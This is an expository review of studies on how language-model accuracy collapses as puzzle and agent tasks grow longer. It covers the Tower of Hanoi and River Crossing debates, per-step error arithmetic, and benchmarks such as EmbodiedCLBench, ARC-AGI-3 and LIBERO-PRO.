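
Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

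Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had included such cases and counted them as failures. In a revised version of their paper, they restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs and note that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

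Lawsen's second objection was that models run out of room to write the answer, or stop early when it would be very long. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. A 15-disk solution would then need about 330,000 tokens, far above the models' limit of 64,000. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain the failures there. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end of the solution. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves.

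Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. This shows that they could state a correct method, but not that they could carry it out move by move, so the two sides were partly measuring different abilities. The Apple team points out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

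Early errors are good evidence against the output limit as the main cause, but a model with the same accuracy on every move would also make them. A player who gets 99% of moves right makes the first mistake after about 100 moves on average, however many disks there are. Accumulated mistakes could therefore explain much of the collapse without any change in the model's reasoning.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. It nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet usually went wrong in River Crossing after about four moves. Its accuracy per move therefore seems to have depended on the puzzle and its size. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity may matter more than the number of moves.

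The study also lacked a human comparison. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, broadly accepts Apple's conclusion but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. If people fail at the same point, the collapse is weak evidence of a fault specific to language models.

### Later tests on the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for only a few moves at a time. The model no longer had to produce one long answer, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed their moves, they did worse and often got stuck in loops.

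The results on River Crossing were very different once the tests included only solvable cases. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves are safe. So the number of pairs is a poor difficulty setting unless the researcher also controls the size of the boat.

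*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that made one Tower of Hanoi move at a time and saw the resulting position before choosing the next. This did not delay the collapse either. Together with the staged test, this result shows that shorter answers alone do not prevent the collapse.

Correcting errors at every step can make very long tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps, the length of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, by giving each move to separate model calls and taking a vote. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three attempts is right 99.97% of the time. This raises the chance of solving an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, from 8% to about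 93%. However, the result reflects the performance of the whole system, and its designers supplied the division into steps.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and steep drops on larger ones, often of more than 50%. They take a sudden drop as a sign that a model relies on rough rules of thumb, since they expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. But they also give the formula pⁿ, which produces a sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi with no change in reasoning. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which exists even when accuracy declines gradually.

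By contrast, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at block-stacking tasks, which are related to the fourth Apple puzzle. The model still did well when the researchers disguised the task so that it no longer looked like block stacking, which makes it less likely that the model was just recalling familiar examples.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a test in which early mistakes cannot accumulate. A random hidden formula consists of a series of terms, and its output shows only whether an odd or even number of them are true. The model receives the first g terms, all correct, along with new examples of inputs and outputs. It must then find the next term, which requires cancelling out the effect of the terms it already knows.

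As g grew, the models' accuracy on this single next term collapsed, even for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Assuming constant accuracy per step is therefore too generous here, although each step also requires more calculation as g increases. Accuracy largely held up when the models could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools to test the models' own reasoning. A score on these puzzles thus means little unless the researcher reports whether the model could run code.

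### Household tasks in EmbodiedCLBench

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar control to simulated household tasks. The agent sees an image of a room and picks its next move from a list, such as walking to a cup or picking it up. The researchers adjust the number of "atomic actions" in a task, each of which takes three steps. They chose a simulator that developers have not widely used for training, to reduce the risk of contamination.

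The paper tests two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, each with four programs that let a model act as an agent: OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. Neither model was trained on the benchmark, by reinforcement learning or otherwise, and the paper does not describe their earlier training. The results therefore show how existing models perform on longer tasks, but not how reinforcement learning affected that performance.

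In the experiment that varied task length, Qwen3.8-Flash with Hermes solved 28% of tasks with three atomic actions and 4% of those with six. The test was zero-shot, meaning the agent had no practice on related tasks. The shortest solution takes nine steps with three atomic actions and 18 with six. If the agent's chance of success at each step stayed the same, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate, reducing it from 28% to about 8%. Greater length alone would therefore account for most of the fall.

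The step limit may explain some of the rest. Agents could take three more steps than the shortest solution, whatever its length. That allowed a third more steps on a nine-step task but only a sixth more on an 18-step task, so the longer tasks also left proportionally less room for error.

The agents did much better when they first completed two simpler, related tasks and kept the record in their input. Their success rate was then 72% on tasks with three atomic actions and 32% on tasks with six. Their advantage over zero-shot agents settled at about 30 percentage points as tasks grew longer. In a separate experiment on tasks with four atomic actions, one practice task brought most of the benefit, and adding up to five more brought no consistent improvement. Practice did not change the models' weights, so such a test measures how well an agent uses recent experience rather than zero-shot generalisation.

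### Unfamiliar games and altered robot tasks

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents on turn-based games without instructions. Agents have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels of a game build on earlier ones. When the benchmark came out, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so it penalises wasteful play as well as failure. These first results predate the leading models of late 2026 and are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

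*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests for memorisation in models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. These models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. They succeed more than 90% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, whose test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations. When *LIBERO-PRO* changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings, the success rate can fall to zero.

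Some of the failures show why the models failed. Models kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with a different object, and their actions hardly changed when the instructions were nonsense. These models learned by imitation, so the result is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but the same changes would also test an agent trained on reward.
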